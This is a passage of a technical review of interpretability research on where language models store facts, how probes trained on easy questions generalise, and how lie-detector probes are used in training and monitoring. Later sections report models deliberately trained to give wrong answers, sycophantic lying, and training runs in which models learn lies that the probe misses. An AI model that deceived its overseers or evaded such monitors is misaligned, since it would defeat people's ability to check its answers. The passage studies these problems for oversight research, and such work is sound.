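The first two standards can give different results when a network stores copies of a fact. For instance, the toy matrix W from the editing example could hold the Paris and Tokyo facts while V holds only a spare copy of Tokyo → Japan.

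| What somebody removes | Sum for Tokyo | Sum for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| The Tokyo pair in W | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| The Tokyo pair in V | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Both Tokyo pairs | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| All of W | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both Tokyo pairs store the fact, and either one is sufficient to produce Japan. Neither is necessary, because Japan is still the top output when one is missing. Someone who removed all of W would wrongly conclude that it stores Paris but not Tokyo.

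In this example, a careful observer could at least see the score for Japan fall from 2 to 1. That drop would not occur if the copy were dormant and contributed only after the main component failed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the person who receives an object, as with Jerry and Mary. Three attention heads perform much of this task. In the intact model, the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

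They proved that no score based on single components in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their remedy is to remove the known heads S first and measure each other head u twice:

```
growth(u) = effect of removing u with S gone − effect of removing u with S present
```

Ranking heads by growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. The method could also apply to stored facts, but these numbers don't, because these heads copy a name from the prompt.

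*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when one component is ablated, the others usually compensate only partly. Ablation therefore still reveals the few components that matter much more than the rest, but it can give misleading results for borderline ones.

But compensation doesn't always mean there is a copy. Suppose a main component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, another component always subtracts half of whatever the main one adds, and the rest of the model adds 3, for a total of 5. Removing the main component also ends the subtraction, so the total becomes 3. The model loses 2 instead of 4, as if something had repaired half the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the subtracting component a counterweight. They told the two cases apart by turning the main signal down in steps. A dormant backup would do nothing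 until the signal had weakened past some point, while a counterweight changes in proportion from the start.

In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components downstream of the main neurons responded in proportion to changes in those neurons, and 52 of them were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested on GPT-2 small's name task were also counterweights. The 81 components were chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, an answer that survives ablation is weak evidence of a spare copy until someone shows that the supposed copy can produce the answer by itself.

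### One neuron for one entity

The best recent evidence for the concentrated view concerns people and places rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for entity cells, MLP neurons that respond to one entity. The title refers to the old neuroscience idea that a single brain cell might recognise your grandmother.

One study ran seven models on phrases about 200 well-known entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of each name, it looked for the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation relative to its activation on 399 generic prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, that neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the versions of "Paris" in several scripts also shared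 a neuron.

Suppressing a cell meant multiplying its activation by a number between 1 and −3. With a multiplier of −3, Qwen2.5-7B's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test.

Multiplying a neuron by −3 can also outweigh a copy of the fact stored elsewhere. In the toy example with two Tokyo copies, zeroing the pair in W leaves (0, 1), which is still Japan. Multiplying the pair by −3 gives (0, −3) + (0, 1) = (0, −2), so Japan comes last even though V's copy is intact. This suppression shows that a cell can block recall, but not that the model has no other way to identify Obama.

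The activation test is more convincing. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average internal vector of an entity, and then set one neuron to the value it takes for Obama. They scored the 109 questions the model could answer with the name present, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five.

| Activation at "X" | Questions answered |
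|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

Using one neuron succeeded for 41 of 79 entities, compared with 42 using several. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of nine strengths for each entity.

The published list of cells suggests that some are less specific than the name implies. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. In both pairs the longer name ends in the shorter one, and the search used only the last token, so these cells may respond to a place, or to its name, wherever it occurs.

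The result also weakens outside the Qwen family:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The activation test allowed up to five neurons per entity. In Llama and Mistral, activating a few neurons restored recall for only 5 of the 200 entities. Suppressing cells in OLMo also affected the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain the gap between models.

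### Different weights for different kinds of question

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same weights to answer "What is the capital of France?" as it does to pick Paris from four options. They built all three standards into a search. For each fact and each type of question, they trained a mask, which is a list of on/off switches for every MLP neuron and attention head. Switching a neuron off has the same effect as setting its weights to zero. Training minimised

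```
loss = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + 10 × L_spar
```

- L_nec is low if the right answer falls to chance when the chosen components are off.
- L_suff is low if the answer returns after somebody replaces "France" with "xx" and copies in the chosen components' activations from the original question.
- L_spec is low if neither step changes other facts on the same type of question, or the same fact on other types.
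- L_spar is low if the mask chooses few components.

They trained masks for 437 facts across OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B, and for a smaller set in Gemma 2 27B, then tested the masks on new wordings. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the chosen components lowered accuracy on the target question by 29% to 89%, depending on the type of question. Accuracy on everything else changed by at most 8%. Copying the components' activations into the corrupted question recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

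The first round of searches forced the masks for different question types to be separate. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped that rule, two masks for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. That is more than the 0.4% that random sets share, but far less than a common store would produce.

They argue that these results rule out a single store of facts that each question format reads through its own machinery. If the network worked that way, removing the machinery for multiple choice would have damaged every multiple-choice answer, and removing the store would have damaged the fact in every format, but the masks did neither. However, L_spec penalises any component whose removal damages the same fact in another format, so the search would avoid a shared store even if one existed. It would avoid an entity cell for France, for example. The masks therefore show that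 some components serve one fact in one format, but they don't rule out a component that serves it in every format.

A separate experiment avoids this problem by following 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B. If all formats draw on one store, a model that can recall a fact in one format should also recall it in any other format it has learned. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. Some of these failures may reflect weak skill at the format, since the experiment counted a format as learned once the model reliably answered a quarter of the facts in it.

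Step-by-step reasoning also changed the effect of ablation. When Gemma 2 9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing the components for one format cut performance on direct answers by 20% to 72%, but on answers after reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Removing the components for a different format harmed reasoning more than direct answers. The model apparently reaches the fact in several ways when it reasons first.

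### Several routes through the layers

Hochman and colleagues studied whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer "German".

1. They froze the activation at the name after one layer and copied it into all later layers, then looked for the earliest layer where the answer survived. On average, this was around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.
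2. They tried to skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. The layers they kept passed the name's activation directly from one to the next, and the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.
3. They repeated the search without the limit from step 1, so that it could find routes that finish later.

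| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps on the first route, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps on the second route | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the start of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They conclude that models store a fact across several layers that have to work together.

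The experiments don't establish that every layer essential to a route holds part of the fact. A layer could also be essential because it converts the name into a key that a later layer recognises, or because it turns the result into a readable form. The study lists these roles but doesn't establish which layer plays which, so one layer could hold "German" while the rest prepare its input.

The second routes are also less certain than the first. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses them in normal operation or they are left over from training. Their position also depends on the method, since they finished about three or four layers later when skipped layers received the name's own earlier activation instead of Bill Gates's. The study replaced activations without removing any weights, so a second route through different layers may be a spare copy, but the study doesn't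 prove that it is.

### Whether the studies conflict

Recalling a fact involves recognising the entity, retrieving the attribute and producing an answer in the required form. The entity cells are involved in recognition. Yona and colleagues describe them as access points to factual circuits that may be distributed, so they don't claim that one neuron holds everything about Obama. The routes cover the steps from the name to the attribute, and the masks can include components from any stage.

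All three findings could hold in one model. A neuron in layer 2 might mark the subject as Obama, several later layers might add his spouse and birthplace, and different neurons might turn these into an answer for each type of question. The depths are compatible with this order, since entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B lie in layers 0 to 5 and attributes are ready by about layer 5 or 8 in the other two models.

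The evidence on recognition is mixed. Hochman and colleagues moved the name's activation into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would write out the full name. This worked at one or more points along only 12.9% of the first routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3, which they take as a sign that recall doesn't need an explicit identity step. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that a failed probe is. But the poor activation results for Llama's entity cells point the same way, and concentrated recognition may occur only in some models.

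No study here settles whether the attributes themselves have spare copies. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating their search for one fact and one question type, each time excluding the components already found, to see whether more necessary and sufficient sets exist. But that search would miss copies because it requires each set to be necessary. In the toy example, neither Tokyo pair is necessary alone, so the search has to take both at once and finds nothing in the next round. If a later round did find a second set, the two sets would probably be successive stages of one route, both of which the answer has to pass through.

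A better version of the search would require only that a set of weights be sufficient to restore the answer and specific to the fact, without penalizing effects on other question types. After finding one such set, researchers would keep it switched off and search for another. If the second search fails for most facts, the concentrated view is right about attributes. If the searches keep succeeding, and removing all the sets together does much more damage than the sum of removing each one separately, the facts have spare copies. Running the same search on facts the model doesn't know would show whether the search can produce answers that the weights never stored.

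Qwen2.5-7B would be the natural model for this, because researchers could test its entity cells on the same facts, setting each cell to its average activation instead of reversing it. If recognizing an entity depends on that one neuron, the model should lose every fact about the entity in every format. The computing time is manageable. Elhelo and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics processor per fact, so five rounds on 100 facts would take roughly 2,500 hours, compared with the 2,200 they estimate for their main study.

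## Probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

Ablation studies and ordinary probes both start from facts that researchers already know, since someone has to label a probe's training examples. But people would most like to check a model's answers to questions they can't label themselves.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, called this the scalable oversight problem. Models learn from a reward signal, and a good signal is hard to give when nobody can easily tell whether an output is right. An example discussed on AXRP was a model that runs a company, where no supervisor could fully check the complicated actions it takes over a long period.

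A model can represent more than it outputs, so a probe might help people evaluate answers they can't check themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty of evaluation to an information asymmetry between a very capable model and the people evaluating it. If the model's activations already separate right answers from wrong ones, a probe trained on questions that people can check might also work on questions they can't. This requires the model to represent the right answer to the hard question along the same direction that the probe learned from the easy ones.

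### Training on easy labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using questions that already have reliable answers and pretending that people could label only the easy ones. Their motive was partly practical, since even PhD holders and students get up to 40% of questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics.

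Their linear probe chooses among answer options. For each option, they ran the question and the option through the frozen model and joined the last token's activations from the middle and last layers into a vector z, which has 16,384 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The probe computes w · z for each option and picks the highest score. Anything in z that depends only on the question adds the same amount to every option's score, so it can't affect the choice.

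They compared the probe with two other ways of using labelled examples, which were putting up to ten solved questions in the prompt and fine-tuning with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. They trained the probe and QLoRA on 160 questions each.

The seven measures of hardness were school grade, an expert's rating, the thinking skill required, the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and how badly smaller models did on the question. These measures correlated only weakly, so a question can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

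To score the results, they used the Supervision Gap Recovered:

```
SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)
```

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the training examples, and "Unsupervised" means asking the model directly with no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% without examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones. Then the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. If the easy-trained model had scored one point lower, the SGR would have been 70%, so small errors in accuracy change the SGR a lot when the gap between the hard-trained and unsupervised accuracies is narrow.

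The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B with solved examples in the prompt, along with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science, maths and computing) | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
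| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 70% to 100%. The ARC result is solid, but the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. QLoRA's results fell within the same range on every dataset except GSM8k.

The headline figure does not describe the linear probes. Hase and colleagues name prompting and QLoRA as the two most effective methods, and it is for these that they report high recovery across datasets. The probe can't be used on GSM8k, which has no answer options. Elsewhere it did learn something useful. In a separate comparison, with questions of mixed difficulty for both training and testing, its accuracy was close to QLoRA's:

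| Dataset | No examples | Linear probe | Solved examples in prompt | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| MMLU | 48.3 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 52.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 66.4 |

The best evidence for training probes on easy questions comes from two experiments, one on labeling costs and one on labeling errors. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, a probe trained on easy questions more often than not beat one trained on hard questions with the same labeling budget. On MMLU, easy questions were also better training data when at least 10% of their labels were wrong and hard questions were mislabeled twice as often.

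The SGR fell as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, solved examples from 8th grade gave an SGR of 74%, and examples from 3rd grade gave 57%. Model size had little effect. With high-school examples, the SGR on college questions was close to 100% for all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Hase said on AXRP that third-grade science examples help with college questions by cueing knowledge and skills the model already gained in pre-training, and that the model learns little from the examples. He and his colleagues also tried trivial examples, such as how many legs a dog normally has, and these gave very roughly half of the benefit. The other half presumably came from cueing the subject.

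If that is right, the results apply to a model that can already do the task. Hase contrasted this with a novel task, where the supervisors don't know the method and the training data don't contain it, and neural networks have often failed at that kind of generalisation. The paper states two further limits. People have managed to label its hard questions, unlike an unsolved scientific question, and the models may have memorised the answers to some of the test questions in pre-training.

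### Training on a weaker model's labels

OpenAI published a closely related study at about the same time, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. The score is

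```
PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)
```

The PGR (performance gap recovered) is like the SGR, but its baseline is the small model's accuracy rather than the large model's untrained accuracy. Suppose the small model gets 40%, and the large model gets 50% untrained, 55% when trained on the small model's labels and 60% when trained on correct ones. The PGR is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 75%, while the SGR's baseline would give (55 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 50%. The two papers' percentages are therefore not comparable.

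Another difference is that easy-to-hard training uses only the questions that a supervisor can answer reliably, whereas weak-to-strong training uses all of them, including those the supervisor labels incorrectly. Hase told AXRP that OpenAI's paper also included some easy-to-hard experiments, and that their results looked better than the weak-to-strong ones. He suspects that clean labels are especially valuable.

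The large model may learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds a training term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most datasets. This should help when the model's first prediction is better than the label, and do harm when it isn't. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and that the strong model should not train for too long on weak labels.

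The gap in ability between supervisor and student is a harder problem. On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR was high when the supervisor nearly matched the strong model's ceiling, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. Hase and colleagues' stable results across model sizes don't contradict this, because Hase's team kept the labels correct as they made the student larger.

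### Training without labels

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022, looks for a truth direction without using any labels to train the probe. It relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The method writes each question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't succeed merely by detecting which word came last. A linear probe then gives each version a score between 0 and 1. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, give the quantity that training minimises as the sum of two terms:

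```
consistency = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))²
confidence  = min(p_yes, p_no)²
```

If p_yes is 0.9 and p_no is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every question is perfectly consistent, so the confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25 per question. The final truth score is the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no, here 0.85.

A probe that scores every false answer highly satisfies both terms just as well, so researchers still need a few labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". Mallen and colleagues cite a finding that even using labels for this one choice can make some probes with random weights look good.

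The more serious objection is that other properties behave the same way as truth. If the prompt mentions that Alice has an opinion on each question, "Alice would agree" is also consistent and confident, so the two terms can't distinguish it from "this is true". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) credits Sebastian Farquhar and others with demonstrating this in 2023, when CCS picked up whether a character in the prompt agreed with a statement. A later proposal was to cluster the activations and normalise each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this in some of their tests and did not think it changed their conclusions.

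Newer label-free methods have a related weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that the model finds logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. The paper also tests the method on a task it should fail, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

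### A model that answers wrongly on purpose

Oversight matters most when the model's own answer is unreliable, and Hase and colleagues' tests don't cover that case. Mallen and colleagues created such a case by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained Bob. On addition, for example, a model in Bob's context would accept 31 + 24 = 65, because Bob's sums have a first digit one too high.

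The probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best was an ordinary supervised probe that received both the "true" and "false" versions of each question, with an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had 0.53, and a probe trained with correct labels from Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two.

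CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it was also trained on the hard questions. It can train on them because it needs no labels, which is supposed to be its advantage. However, CCS rarely tracked what the model would say, while supervised probes sometimes did in later layers. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well as in its best layer.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the design favours that outcome, because each model still had to answer correctly for Alice, so training encouraged it to keep computing the truth. Training would not encourage this in a model that was never rewarded for the truth on hard questions.

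### Results from newer models

Results since then depend heavily on what changes between training and testing. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post about Llama 2 13B, trained about 1,500 probes and tested them across 18 datasets. Of the probes on middle and later layers, 36% reached at least 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. A commenter pointed out that this measure can make a useless probe look good. For example, when the best probe is only 62.5% accurate, guessing at 50% accuracy meets the 80% threshold. The author replied that the accuracies used for comparison looked sensible.

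Critics of truth probes showed early on that a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" could fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that whether this happens depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got nearly every negated one wrong. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

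Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder step by step, and the probes failed in two ways. A probe trained on lists of two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the answer was decodable but lay in a different direction. Results on arithmetic were worse. Probes worked well on sums with one operation, but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three, and with one of the prompts even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59. Better easy training data can't fix that last case, because the probe finds little even when trained on the hard statements. They tested only the last token of each statement, in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

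Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. Probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But nearly all of them failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Training on all the kinds of data together fixed this, so a direction that covers every case exists, but probes trained on one kind of truth don't find it. Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it.

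Canavan and colleagues trained easy-to-hard probes on simple comparisons of numbers. In their one striking success, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B distinguished malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87. No other method they tested exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training commands were safe. However, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the 8B model.

They also tested prompts that contained distractions. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When they asked about the factual accuracy of politicians' statements, nearly all methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When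 they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths.

Other studies train probes to predict whether the model's own answer will be right. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained one on trivia questions, using only activations from before the model answered. The probe transferred to other datasets but not to maths word problems. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model spent more effort on reasoning. A small neural network used as a probe still reached 0.76, so some of the signal was still present but harder for a linear probe to read. The questions that were hard for the model also matched less closely those that were hard for people, which complicates a method that starts from questions people find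 easy.

Probes of this kind may only be detecting which questions are hard. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) re-examined a result of this type using many attempts by one model at each of 22 maths problems. With each problem's average activation removed, a probe trained to tell right attempts from wrong ones had an AUROC of 0.49 near the start of the reasoning and never rose above 0.56. Most of the small remaining signal came from three problems, and in two of those the wrong attempts were much shorter. Such a probe would barely help a supervisor choose between two answers to the same question. Hase and colleagues' probe isn't open to this objection, because it compares options within one question.

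### What a successful probe would show

If a probe trained on easy questions did well on hard ones in every test above, that would show that the right answers are decodable but, as with any activation probe, not which weights produce them. Hase and colleagues' probe uses activations from a middle layer and the last layer together, so it doesn't single out a layer either. Poulis and colleagues probed layer by layer and found that simple facts became decodable early and arithmetic much later. The model also may not use the direction a probe finds. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along their general truth direction, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones fell slightly. Shifting along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly raised it slightly.

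For oversight, it matters more whether the probe tracks truth or what a human would call true than where the answer comes from. Easy questions can't separate truth from human approval, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for whether an answer is true and the second for whether a human grader would approve of it, and the model represents approval three times as strongly. On easy questions graders are always right, so true answers give (1, 3) and false ones give (−1, −3). Every training step then pushes the probe's weights in the direction (1, 3).

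| Answer | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, true | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Easy, false | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Hard, true, but graders would reject it | (1, −3) | −8 |
| Hard, false, but graders would approve it | (−1, 3) | 8 |

The probe is perfect on the easy questions and wrong on every hard question that graders get wrong. A control task wouldn't reveal this, as with Gurnee and colleagues' probe for politicians. Hase and colleagues' hard questions wouldn't either, because their correct answers are the ones that experts approve. *How well do truth probes generalise?* used TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are common misconceptions, to try to rule out a similar confusion. Nearly all of its best probes detected more than how likely a statement is to be said. In the comments, though, the author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what people think is true.

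Training examples where truth and approval disagree would help. In the toy example, adding the third row to the training data, labelled as true, would force the probe to rely on the first number. People can write such examples for easy questions by having a user insist on an obvious mistake. Ying and colleagues' joint training worked in much this way. They warn that no training set is sure to cover every kind of deception, which is a reason to be cautious about using lie detectors in training. Canavan and colleagues add that a failure on the real task could go unnoticed, because nobody has the labels that would expose it.

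A more informative test would use questions that experts answered wrongly when the model was trained but have since settled. If the output of a probe trained on easy questions matched the later answer rather than the experts' earlier one, the probe would be hard to explain as a detector of human approval.

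## Probes in the training and monitoring of models

Easy questions can't separate a classifier that tracks truth from one that tracks human approval. Sam Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this difficulty into a model problem for interpretability researchers. They receive two classifiers that give the same answer on every available example, although one does the intended task and the other does a related task. To tell which is which, they have to look at how each classifier reaches its answers.

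### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks and his coauthors solved an easy case in which they had only the bad classifier. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to separate biographies of male professors from biographies of female nurses. Because gender and profession always went together in this data, the classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, it got the gender right 87% of the time and the profession 62%.

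They then repaired the classifier without using the balanced set. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 directions in the model's activations that contributed most to the classifier's answers. They looked at the text that activated each direction and the words it promoted, and judged that 55 concerned gender. One activated on female names, and another promoted "himself", "beard" and "bald". Setting these 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the classifier on the same biographies with the 55 still at zero raised it to 93%, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

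"Beard" is obviously irrelevant to being a professor, but Marks expects the method to fail at separating truth from human approval, because directions for "true" and "true according to smart humans" would activate on much the same text. He is more hopeful about measurement tampering. If an AI system guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera, a classifier for "the diamond appears on camera" has to represent the camera, while a classifier for "the diamond is in the vault" may not need to.

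A commenter doubted that the test was as strict as it looked, since the autoencoders were trained on general web text, which presumably includes female professors. Marks replied that he strongly expected the ambiguous biographies alone would be enough to interpret the directions, but he gave no result to confirm this.

Another commenter liked the research but objected to calling it scalable oversight. The commenter argued that the term usually means judging a model's actions in a particular case, which is a separate problem from whether the model would behave badly on inputs that nobody is considering. By the commenter's reasoning, a definition that covered both would make scalable oversight the whole of AI safety. Marks mostly agreed and edited his post, but he still thought the work could help with particular cases, for instance by showing which answers deserve closer scrutiny.

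### Sending suspicious answers to an expert

That is roughly how Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) uses a probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied it at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers. A cheap labeller who can't spot a plausible lie will sometimes choose it, and the model learns to lie. An expert would notice, but nobody can afford to have experts check everything. SOLiD rations their time:

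1. Experts label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. Researchers train a linear probe on the sample, using the residual stream in the middle layer at the end of each answer.
3. The probe scores all the other answers. Those above a threshold go to an expert and the rest go to a cheap labeller.
4. The resulting choices train a reward model, which predicts what labellers prefer, and the reward model then trains the language model.

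The experiments used no human labellers. A lie that the probe missed received a reward R of 2, a truthful answer received 1 and a flagged lie received −1. The chance of preferring the lie was

```
P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))
```

This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the probe catches 60% of lies, the average is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 73%, or about 36%, so the truth still usually wins. But a model can beat this average by specialising in the kind of lie that the probe misses.

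The test data, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its chief financial officer asks the app's assistant if anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave found that training could produce either honest models or models that lied undetected. The outcome depended on the share of lies the probe caught, how freely the model explored new answers during training, and how close training kept it to an honest starting model.

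In a larger FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (June 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They let every model drift about equally far from its starting point. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable for Llama when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, and for Qwen when it caught at least 90%. They ran few experiments at the largest size.

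The probe caught 99% of lies in the labelling data. The 14% rate of undetected deception doesn't contradict this, because it refers to answers the model wrote after training. The final test also counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, so a lower threshold might catch more lies, but with more false alarms.

Better probes explain only part of the trend, since the AUROC was above 0.98 at every model size. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. But larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning, which offset this.

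Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that rejects every flagged answer without consulting an expert. It did about as well. Both versions left roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

The probe's training data mattered much more. The table shows how many honest answers the probe wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies on DolusChat. MASK is a set of situations that put pressure on a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts is a set of 612 simple statements.

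| Probe's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not tested |

Experts would have to review at least 430 of every 1,000 honest Qwen answers instead of 19, which would eliminate most of the savings. A probe trained on text from other models also did badly on text that an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote, flagging more than half of the honest answers at its most sensitive settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to match the probe's training data to the data they use to train the model, and to spend on this before anything else.

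The test was favourable to SOLiD in other ways. Every comparison paired a truth with a lie that contradicted something in the prompt, so a monitor that only read the text could have caught the lie. Experts could also recognise each lie. SOLiD makes better use of experts' time, but it doesn't help with questions that no expert can settle. Those would require a probe that generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

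### Using the probe's score as the training signal

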